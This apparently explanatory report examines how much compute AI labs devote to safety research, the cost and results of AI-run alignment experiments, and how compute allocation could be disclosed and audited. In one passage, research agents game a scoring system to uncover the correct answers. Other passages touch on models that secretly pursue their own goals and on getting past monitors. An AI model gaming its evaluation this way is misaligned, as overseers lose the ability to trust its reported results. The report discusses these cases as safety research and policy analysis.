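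The content of a lab's safety papers can be better evidence than their number, because some papers describe the models and training runs behind a result. If safety researchers regularly experimented on their lab's newest models and then published only on small or old ones for a year, they may have lost access to chips. They may also have chosen experiments that needed less computing power, or the lab may have stopped naming its newest models in public, so the next step would be to ask the researchers which experiments they requested and were refused.

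## How much computing power safety research can use

A lab may give safety research a small share of its compute because its leaders prefer other uses, or because its safety researchers have few useful experiments to run. OpenAI's leaders turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips, so a lack of useful experiments can't fully explain that team's small budget. How much more compute a larger program could use well depends on how much of the research AI can do and whether people can trust the results.

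### The case for large amounts of compute

When OpenAI made its pledge, it planned to have AI do most of the alignment research. In Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said he wanted to "turn compute into alignment". His team had about 20 people, and he thought it was unlikely to exceed 100 within four years. It would grow mainly by adding AI systems that do research, eventually the equivalent of millions of employees, and adding them would only require more chips.

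The gain depends on how much work is left for people:

output per person = 1 ÷ share of the work that people still do

If people still do 10 percent of the work, each can complete ten times as much as before. At 1 percent they can complete 100 times as much, and at 0.1 percent, 1,000 times. Leike was aiming for 1 percent or less. If every project needs the same amount of compute, total compute use grows at least as fast as the output, because the AI systems doing the research need chips in addition to those their experiments use.

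Some safety methods could use much more compute even without AIs doing the research. For example, a lab can supervise a model by having a second model criticize its answers, and can spend more compute generating many criticisms and keeping the best. Interpretability could need even more. In 2024, Anthropic researchers thought that finding every recognizable pattern inside one of the company's models would take much more compute than it took to train the model.

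Automated researchers can also work on capabilities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing, describes a loop in which better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Leike argued that alignment would still benefit more from automation because it is the smaller field. That would be true if both fields got the same number of automated researchers. But if a lab divided 1,000 of them in proportion to its R&D compute, and safety got 6 percent of that compute, only 60 would work on safety.

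Leike's team tried using GPT-4 for alignment research and found it wasn't capable enough. Newer models can do some of the work, and two recent studies show what it costs.

### What AI-run experiments have used

Anthropic published the first study in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a large model on a small model's flawed labels without passing on the mistakes. Their score measured how much of the lost accuracy they recovered:

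gap recovered = (large model's accuracy − small model's accuracy) ÷ (large model's accuracy with correct labels − small model's accuracy)

For example, if the small model is right 60 percent of the time and the large model would reach 80 percent with correct labels, a method that gets the large model to 75 percent scores 0.75.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. Running the agents and training the models cost about $18,000. The models were small, and each training run took less than two hours.

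The agents' best score rose as their total hours increased, so more compute helped, but so did human guidance. Nine agents that the researchers started in different directions improved faster and finished with a higher score than nine that chose their own. The unguided agents soon converged on a few ideas.

The high score also overstated the practical gain. The researchers tried one of the best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected they had applied it poorly. Some agents also gamed the scoring system, for instance by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Wen and colleagues concluded that designing good tests was replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck.

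Experiments this cheap would not use up a large budget. The lower estimate of Anthropic's safety compute, $1.4 billion a year, would pay for about 78,000 of them. To run that many, the company would need to find more than 200 suitable problems every day and then decide which results to believe.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), in which agents worked on ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each problem until their scores stopped improving or 48 hours had passed. They trained small models with each new method for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip, and typically tried 150 to 200 methods per problem.

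An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. Training 150 models took about 75 chip-hours, which cost roughly $150 at $1.95 per chip-hour. The total for one problem was about $1,100, excluding the literature search, monitoring and scoring.

In the study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the best methods for each problem closed between 26 percent (for sycophancy) and 96 percent (for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The revised title's narrower claim is better, because the agents worked only on failures that existing tests could measure.

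The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. But the agents got feedback on every attempt, while each researcher had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed.

Scores rose as the agents tried more methods, but some of that increase may have been luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by 3 points, the best of the first 10 would score about 5 points too high on average, and the best of all 150 about 8. But luck can't explain the whole result, because the top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw.

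Extra compute did not always help. Chen and colleagues found that larger training sets did not improve scores. Starting from a human idea didn't help either, although it had in the April experiment. The newer agents began by surveying existing methods, which may have given them much of what a human adviser would have suggested.

They also tried a larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't received most of its alignment training. It tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 percent of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples. The released model, with Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72 percent. This suggests well-chosen data can replace a lot of training, at least for these ten failures. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning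 on other tasks.

Harder safety problems could need far more compute. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. The table shows how the compute needed to test 150 methods changes with the length and size of each test. The two larger tests are hypothetical.

| Test of each method | Chip-hours for 150 methods | Cost at $1.95 per chip-hour |
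|---|---|---|
| Half an hour on 1 chip | 75 | About $150 |
| 10 hours on 8 chips | 12,000 | About $23,000 |
| 3 days on 100 chips | 1,080,000 | About $2.1 million |

At $2.1 million each, the same $1.4 billion would pay for fewer than 700 searches a year. A lab could therefore run out of compute even with no more ideas than it has today. Current AI-run experiments cost little partly because researchers chose problems they can study quickly on small models.

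### What may be scarcer than chips

A lab can run thousands of experiments and still misjudge whether a model is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could happen even if the AI systems doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm just to see what it does. They have to rely on substitute tests, such as whether it answers set questions honestly, and judge how much the results mean.

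People often make that judgment badly, and training an AI on their approval can teach it to produce mistakes they don't notice. Reviewers may also rush if there is too much work to check. This is less of a problem in capability research because researchers can train a model, measure its performance and try again.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn about studies that share a hidden flaw. Suppose there is an even chance that a model secretly pursues its own goals. Ten AI-written studies each have a 50 percent chance of catching such a model, and none ever gives a false alarm. If all ten find nothing and their errors are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and couldn't have caught anything, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 9 percent. Ten more studies with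 the same assumption would barely lower that chance, however much compute they used.

This is an argument about future systems, not a measurement of how often reviewers fail. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. But the problem would explain why a careful lab might hesitate to expand AI-run research faster than it can check the results.

Good ideas may also be scarce. AI can generate plenty of ideas, but two researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said the harder part was telling the good ones from the bad. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that created tests for AI systems and found that people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas.

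That advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the next steps suggested by AI and by researchers at 129 points where the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the work, judged which step was better. It rated the step from Anthropic's best model as better in 51 percent of comparisons in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The rise suggests that AI's judgment is improving, but it doesn't show that AI has better judgment than people overall, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen poorly.

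A shortage of experienced supervisors also limits how much computing power safety research can use. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a summary of interviews with team leads, founders and hiring managers, describes many talented junior researchers entering AI safety and too few senior people to supervise them. The same shortage could limit AI-run research. If a project once took a researcher 100 hours and AI now does everything except 5 hours of checking, the researcher can complete 20 times as many projects. More chips can't raise that number unless they make checking faster.

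*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, argues that progress on automated alignment depends mainly on building institutional capacity. Some researchers and forecasters have made plans to do most alignment work in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, and the paper rejects the theory behind those plans. If the paper is right, a lab that saves its safety compute for that period may lack the people and procedures to use it well.

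Safety researchers don't have to wait for these shortages to end. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes starting with research that experiments can test, and using it to help automate the conceptual work that experiments can't test. The paper lists compute among the resources this would need. A lab could spend some of that compute on better ways of checking research, which would make the compute it spends later more useful.

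### Proposed shares and the reasons for them

The best-known target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), in which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They argued that the risks were large, that preparation had to begin before the worst ones appeared, and that safety research was far behind. They cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

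Bengio and colleagues described a third as comparable to what these organizations spent on AI capabilities. This is a case for giving safety and capabilities similar priority, but it doesn't estimate how much research would make AI safe. They wrote that they didn't know whether technical work could solve the problems in time. They also warned that using more compute to train bigger models wouldn't solve them, but that doesn't mean safety experiments need little compute.

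Their target covers a wide range of work, including reducing bias and defending society against misuse. If a lab starting from Anthropic's 6 percent applied the target to computing power alone, its safety researchers would get more than five times as much.

Leike told Filan that OpenAI's 20 percent had to be large enough to show that the company was serious, but that a much larger share would have raised doubts about whether it could still train frontier models. He thought the team might need less than 20 percent, or might have to ask for more. He also said that compute "secured to date" included purchase orders.

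The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, does not propose a fixed share of compute for safety research. Its 2026 report responds to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development. IFP would first identify the automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for it. If a lab crossed a threshold, policymakers would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to safer uses.

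Supporters and skeptics of pacing disagree about how much automation will speed up AI, and IFP thinks concrete thresholds could help them compromise. Skeptics would give up little if the dangerous acceleration never came. But IFP would encourage labs to use computing power not only for safety research but also for making society more resilient, serving more customers or building new applications, so a lab could follow the proposal without giving its safety researchers any more computing power.

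None of these proposals measures what additional safety compute would achieve. Gan calculates shares, around 15 percent in some cases, but assumes diminishing returns instead of measuring them. A lab could measure the returns by giving similar safety problems different amounts of compute and scoring the results on tests that the researchers hadn't seen. The results might look like this invented example.

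| Compute for each problem | Problem A: share of safety gap closed | Problem B: share of safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 40% | 5% |
| 4 units | 55% | 15% |
| 16 units | 58% | 45% |

Going from 4 to 16 units adds 3 percentage points for problem A and 30 for problem B. If most of a lab's safety problems resembled A, 6 percent of R&D compute might be plenty. If most resembled B, and solving them would prevent serious harm, a much larger share would be easier to justify. The lab would also have to repeat the best results on its largest models, since the April experiment showed that success on small ones may not carry over.

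A record of refused requests for computing power and of idle chips would also help show how much safety research can use. If safety researchers left chips idle because they had no good experiments to run or no time to check results, the lab should hire more people or develop better tests before it increases their computing budget.

The lab could also measure how well its reviewers keep up as the amount of research grows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another tries to find them. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, but only 80 of 200 when the amount of research doubles. They now miss 120 errors instead of 20, so the lab should improve its checking before it funds more research. If they instead catch 160 of the 200, checking is not yet a reason to limit compute.

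## How compute use could be classified and audited

To show how much of its computing power goes to safety research, a lab would have to record what its chips did, label each job and let an outsider check the result. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that frontier labs should start doing this soon. Lifland is a researcher at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example supplied Gan's main risk figures. Two colleagues there, Dean and Larsen, have proposed detailed steps. Recording jobs is mostly an engineering task, but labeling them takes judgment because one job can advance both safety and capabilities.

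### Jobs that serve two purposes

Suppose a lab trains a model to follow instructions more faithfully. The model becomes less likely to ignore a limit that its users set, and it also becomes a better product. Every chip-hour contributes to both, so the lab has no natural way to split the compute between safety and capability research. It could instead count tasks. If 100 of the run's 1,000 tasks reward honesty, the lab could count 10 percent of the run as safety research. But a model that stops inventing results is also better at science. Under Dean and Larsen's stricter rule, the whole run counts as capability research.

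Work that begins as safety research can later become useful for improving capabilities. Researchers might spend 50,000 chip-hours building an interpretability tool that traces a model's answers to its internal activity, because they want to detect deception. The lab would label those hours as safety research in good faith. Six months later, another team might discover that the tool also shows why training runs fail, and start using it every day. If auditors judge jobs by their effects, the lab has to revise old reports whenever someone finds a new use for a safety method. If they judge by the researchers' purpose, the lab could keep funding the tool as safety research long after capability teams depended on it. One compromise would be to keep the original label for the first 50,000 hours and label later work on the tool according to which teams use it.

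The same code for testing dangerous abilities can be used for safety work or capability research. A lab that runs a hacking test on a finished model to decide whether to release it is doing safety work. If it runs the same test on 20 versions of an unfinished model and keeps the most skilled one, it is doing capability research. An auditor would therefore need to know what the lab did with the scores.

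Safety monitoring that checks customers' requests for misuse is easy to classify separately, since nobody has to count it as research. Monitoring a training run is harder to classify. Alarms alone don't make the model more capable, but staff may use them to fix faulty tasks, which helps the model learn more from its training.

### Why err toward capability research

Westover and Sheffield defined "capabilities activities" in order to limit the compute that labs use to improve their models. A large cut in these activities should therefore slow AI progress a lot, even if companies adjust or relabel their work to escape the limit. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given job.

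A rule that counted everything an AI company does as capability work would meet these conditions. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower rule because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Their definition excludes "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If auditors found these exemptions too difficult to apply, they suggest that one or both could be removed.

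In doubtful cases, they would rather count too much compute as capability research than too little. Suppose a rule allows a lab to use 15 of its 100 units of compute for capability research. If auditors mislabel 5 units of safety research as capability research, the lab has only 10 units left for real capability research, and AI progress slows more than intended. If they mislabel 15 units of capability research as safety research, the lab can use 30 units, twice the limit.

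That preference makes sense for a limit on capability research, but it makes the same records a poor measure of safety research. If a lab used 10 units of compute for safety, of which 4 had no effect on capabilities and 6 also improved the product, it would report only 4. A low published share would therefore be weak evidence that the lab neglected safety, though a high share would be fairly convincing evidence that it did not.

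The rule could also change which safety research a lab does. Under a limit, the 6 mixed units would come out of the same allowance as the next training run, so managers would have a reason to cut them first. Some of the most useful alignment research may be mixed, because researchers have to try their methods on models in training. A lab could reduce the problem by reporting mixed work as a third category. Regulators could still count it toward the limit, and readers could see how much there was.

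### Requiring publication instead

An earlier proposal avoids most of this sorting. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the US government could require each lab to use minimum shares of its compute for customers and for "transparent" safety research, for example 70 percent and 25 percent. Auditors would check that the lab had published all the code and results from that 25 percent, with limited exceptions, instead of having to decide whether each project was really about safety.

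If a lab used the 25 percent to improve its models, it would be giving the improvement to its competitors, and outsiders could easily notice a flagrant violation. The lab would have only 5 percent of its compute left for private research of any kind.

Labs could misuse the exceptions. Some safety research is dangerous to publish, such as a study of how a model could get past its monitors, and a lab might claim the same danger for work it merely wanted to keep secret. The proposal also assumes that competitors would quickly use what they read, but a method that works only with one lab's data or hardware would be of little use to them even if published. Still, unlike a percentage, the approach would produce safety research that people outside the lab can read and judge.

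### From a log of jobs to a public report

Dean and Larsen would start with a database of all the compute a company uses, measured in chip-hours. Each entry would record the type of chip, the time and several other details.

| Kind of job | What else the lab would record |
|---|---|
| R&D | Owner, code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents the job started |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key, model, amount of text, and whether the text feeds into training |
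| Internal use of models | Access key, model, amount of text, and any R&D jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, amount of text, and the jobs it watches |

For everything except R&D, the lab would also keep the transcript unless the customer or user had an agreement that forbids storing it.

The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start many experiments themselves. An engineer might ask an agent a question that takes a minute of computing, and the agent might then launch 40 training runs. The links let an auditor trace all 40 runs back to the engineer's project. Otherwise, the first request would look like harmless internal use and the runs would have no obvious purpose.

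Next, the lab converts its chip-hours to a common unit. By the ratings Epoch AI uses, a GB200 chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Suppose safety researchers use 10,000 hours on H100s while capability researchers use 36,000 hours on GB200s. Safety has 22 percent of the chip-hours but only 10 percent of the computing power. The conversion ratio is debatable, because chips differ in memory and in how well they suit a given job. At a ratio of 2, the safety share would be 12 percent. Dean and Larsen therefore want each lab to publish its ratios.

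The lab then classifies the jobs, using AI for some of the work and people for the rest. Capability research includes experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models that supports this work. The lab also estimates how much compute sat idle. This estimate must be accurate for the shares to be comparable, and a lab that overstates it could leave some work uncounted.

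Finally, the lab publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen show how their invented disclosure might change if the lab slowed its capability research.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Misuse classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to 98 and 99 percent. The remaining compute appears to be customer use that later feeds into training, which Dean and Larsen put at 2 percent in the first case. They add it to capability research, bringing that category to 66 and 20 percent.

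"Other research" means research with little effect on capabilities, so it can include narrow product work as well as safety. To estimate the safety share, a reader would also need the proposed report's short descriptions of about 30 projects from this category. The lab would choose the projects at random, giving those that used more compute a greater chance of selection. If 18 of the 30 were about safety, safety research would have used an estimated 60 percent of the category's compute, with a 90 percent range of roughly 45 to 75 percent. In the example without pacing, that range would be between 1.8 and 3 percent of all compute. A year of such reports would narrow the range to a few percentage points if the true share stayed steady and each sample contained new projects.

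The sample also makes large mistakes hard to conceal. A mislabeled project that used a tenth of the category's compute would have a 96 percent chance of appearing among the 30. One that used a hundredth would have a 26 percent chance of appearing in any single report and an 84 percent chance across six reports. Readers would still have to recognize the mistake from the lab's short description.

### What an auditor has to establish

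According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm both that the compute they can see went where the lab claims and that the lab has no other compute. An auditor who checks every logged job perfectly will still approve a false report if the lab does some of its research on compute the auditor can't see.

Outside estimates of a lab's total compute are too rough to reveal hidden compute. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI at the end of 2025 spans almost a million H100-equivalents, so a hidden cluster of 200,000 could go unnoticed. An auditor with the lab's contracts, invoices and power records could estimate the total much more accurately. If the bills covered 100 units of compute and the log only 92, the lab would have to account for the other 8. That check would miss compute that another company had paid for.

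Dean and Larsen consider their basic plan too weak to verify a slowdown, because labs under a limit would have strong reasons to get around it. They worry especially about compute outside the company and capability research labeled as something else. They think additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 percent, even against a lab trying to evade the rules. That figure comes from an argument about a system nobody has built, so it is more a design target than a measured error rate.

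If the 6 percent error refers to a lab's total compute, then for OpenAI at the end of 2025 it would have been about 100,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the whole company had two years earlier. That would still be tolerable for a limit on capability research, because a lab that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent, far below the 66 percent in the example. But the error would be too large for measuring safety research, since a lab that reported 4 percent for other research might be doing none.

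A safety figure doesn't need protection against every kind of cheating. Hidden compute would probably go to capability research, so omitting it would inflate the safety share, but only by a limited amount. If a lab reported 100 units of compute and hid another 6, a reported safety share of 4 percent would really be 3.8 percent. Mislabeling is the more serious danger, and an auditor can look for it by reading the code of the largest jobs labeled as safety research, which is much less work than tracking every chip.

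### From disclosure to a cap

The main aim of these proposals is to slow AI development, and a figure for the compute used for safety research would be a useful by-product. Lifland defines pacing as intervening to delay when AI reaches a given capability level. Support for pacing grew quickly in 2026. The open letter from frontier AI employees appeared in the summer, shortly before Lifland and colleagues published their proposal. By September, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for pacing, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026).

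In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, so opponents attack plans that supporters don't hold and supporters promise benefits that wouldn't follow. Leicht expects governments to attempt it anyway, and thinks they will choose a flawed method unless someone develops a better one first.

Dean and Larsen propose that a lab use no more than 15 percent of its compute for capability research. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't expect that to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more durable policy.

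A delay of about that length is plausible because labs' computing power is growing so fast. If a lab cut capability research from 66 to 15 percent of its compute while its total compute quadrupled every year, capability researchers would regain their original amount of compute after 13 months. Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff period gives a delay of about seven months for a cut from 50 to 15 percent. The two estimates start from different shares and make different assumptions, so the gap isn't surprising.

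A cap would not guarantee that safety research got the freed compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research loses 46 percentage points, of which customers receive 32, misuse classifiers 7 and other research 7. Other research still rises from 6 to 37 percent of R&D compute, mostly because capability research has shrunk. A lab could also comply by giving all 46 points to customers, which would be more profitable. Anyone who wanted a cap to increase safety research would have to add a minimum, like the 25 percent in the August proposal.

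Other methods of pacing would affect safety research differently. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, favors keeping labs from using their newest models internally. In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, compare a cap on compute for AI research with a rule that would let labs use only models of a certain age for that research. They think a cap is about as good or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed. A cap slows research immediately, while the age rule has longer-term benefits. Safety researchers might lose access to the best automated help under the age rule unless it exempted them.

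OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each lab would promise not to pass a given limit until it had reached a certain milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI. This would give labs a direct reason to fund safety research, because they couldn't continue without results. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, but cautioned that basing limits on loss has drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a lab could presumably use that later stage to make a model much more capable without approaching the limit.

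Lifland argues that nearly all these methods need compute records anyway. To enforce an age rule, auditors have to be sure that no job anywhere in the company is running a newer model, and to enforce a limit on training, they have to be sure they have seen every training run. This is persuasive for rules that apply to every lab, since competitors would want proof. But a lab that only wanted to give safety research more compute could already do so without these records or audits.

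### Objections about secrecy, cost and cheating

Labs might object that regular reports would help their competitors. If the share of compute used for capability research jumped from one fortnight to the next, a rival could guess that a large training run had begun. A lab could publish quarterly averages and show the shorter periods only to its auditor. The sampled projects should reveal little about future models, because they come from outside capability research. The underlying records are more sensitive because they include code, datasets and customers' transcripts. Auditors could examine these on the lab's own systems, but customers might still object.

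The cost is harder to judge without a trial. Anthropic must already have some of the necessary records, because it estimated its own shares for a week in July. If the full system cost $50 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, that would be about an eighth of 1 percent of what Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026. The financial burden would be greater for smaller labs. Researchers would also lose time explaining their computing jobs to auditors, and they might avoid unusual experiments that are hard to classify.

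People could also satisfy the rules without serving their purpose. Dean and Larsen point out that this can happen without a deliberate lie, because a team leader who knows that safety projects get chips more easily will describe a project in safety terms and may sincerely believe the description. Dean and Larsen propose that each report state explicitly that the company is not doing the things they worry about most. Executives could still lie, or staff could deceive them, but Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive and board who had to sign such a statement would investigate thoroughly to make sure it was true.

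Another objection, which applies more to a cap than to disclosure, is that Chinese labs might overtake American labs if the American labs slow down. Parrack, who writes for the research organization Forethought, replies that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast when the two labs' models are equally capable.

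Those figures fit a rule in which speed grows with the square root of compute, which can also be used to test the proposed cap. If both labs start with 66 percent of their compute in capability research and only the American lab cuts its share, a cut to 20 percent would leave it slightly faster than the Chinese lab, while a cut to 15 percent would leave it about a tenth slower. The American lab would probably begin with a lead and better models to help its researchers, so it might stay ahead for some time. But the margin is small enough that the exact cap matters, as does whether China keeps its present share.

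### What could make disclosure binding

No existing rule in California, the EU or US securities law requires a lab to publish how it divides its compute between safety and capability research, although some could support such a report. Dean and Larsen propose that labs first disclose this split in the safety frameworks that California requires, then move the disclosure to financial reports or a dedicated regulation with stronger penalties.

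California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents. The law doesn't require a breakdown of compute, but if a lab chose to put one in its framework, it would have to do what it had promised. The law also prohibits materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework. It protects certain employees who report dangers, which might help expose a false disclosure.

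The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone would deter very little. The law also allows companies to redact trade secrets from what they publish, and a lab might try to claim that its compute use is a trade secret.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to give the people responsible for managing the most severe risks appropriate resources, including computing power, and to provide enough compute for testing models, but the code doesn't set a minimum share. They must also document how much computation they used to train a model, though these records cover one model at a time and go to regulators on request. European officials could use these terms to ask whether a safety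 team had enough chips, but the public might not learn the answer.

Misstatements have more serious consequences under US securities law. Investors who lose money can sue over material errors in the document a company files before selling shares, and regulators can act against misleading statements in later reports. But no securities rule requires a separate figure for safety compute. A company that volunteered an inaccurate figure would face liability only if the error mattered to investors. Many of them might not care whether safety research received 3 or 6 percent of R&D compute, so a court could find the difference immaterial.

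*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the policy outlet Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI. None had become law by early that month. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Their main provisions concern evaluating models, and Transformer reported none that would require a public breakdown of compute. The SAFE AI Act would come closest in practice, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could inspect compute records. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, however, and Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year's delay assumes a cap in January 2027.

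Gan reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, and agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The Accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI. A lab could pass every audit while moving compute from safety to capability research. The Accord may still be a practical place to begin, because its signatories have accepted the principle of outside audits and could extend them to compute use without waiting for Congress.

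### METR's review as a precedent

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic is the best available test of whether an outsider can examine a frontier lab's confidential records and publish something useful. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR study some of its most sensitive information and publish this important conclusion, despite competing with other labs.

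Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted a lot. But METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell which conclusions require them to trust METR.

Similar terms would work better for a compute audit than for METR's review. METR had to judge how much AI was speeding up research, and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain about what it meant. A compute auditor would mostly check records against the lab's own definition of safety research. If the auditor reported that the true share of compute spent on safety was within half a percentage point of the published figure, the public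 could use that result without seeing any of the individual jobs.

However, the lab should not be able to redact the safety share, the definition behind it or the auditor's estimate of the error, because removing any of these would leave the audit of little use. Auditors should also be free to publish their disagreements with the lab about particular jobs. A statement such as "we would have classified a fifth of this compute as capability research" would reveal no technical secrets, and readers would learn more from it than from a simple approval.

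Anthropic plans to draw its outside evaluators from several organizations. If each could publish independently, a lab would find it harder to replace a critical auditor unnoticed. The evaluators could start with the July 2026 estimate by classifying the same week's jobs themselves and reporting how far their totals differed from Anthropic's 6 percent.
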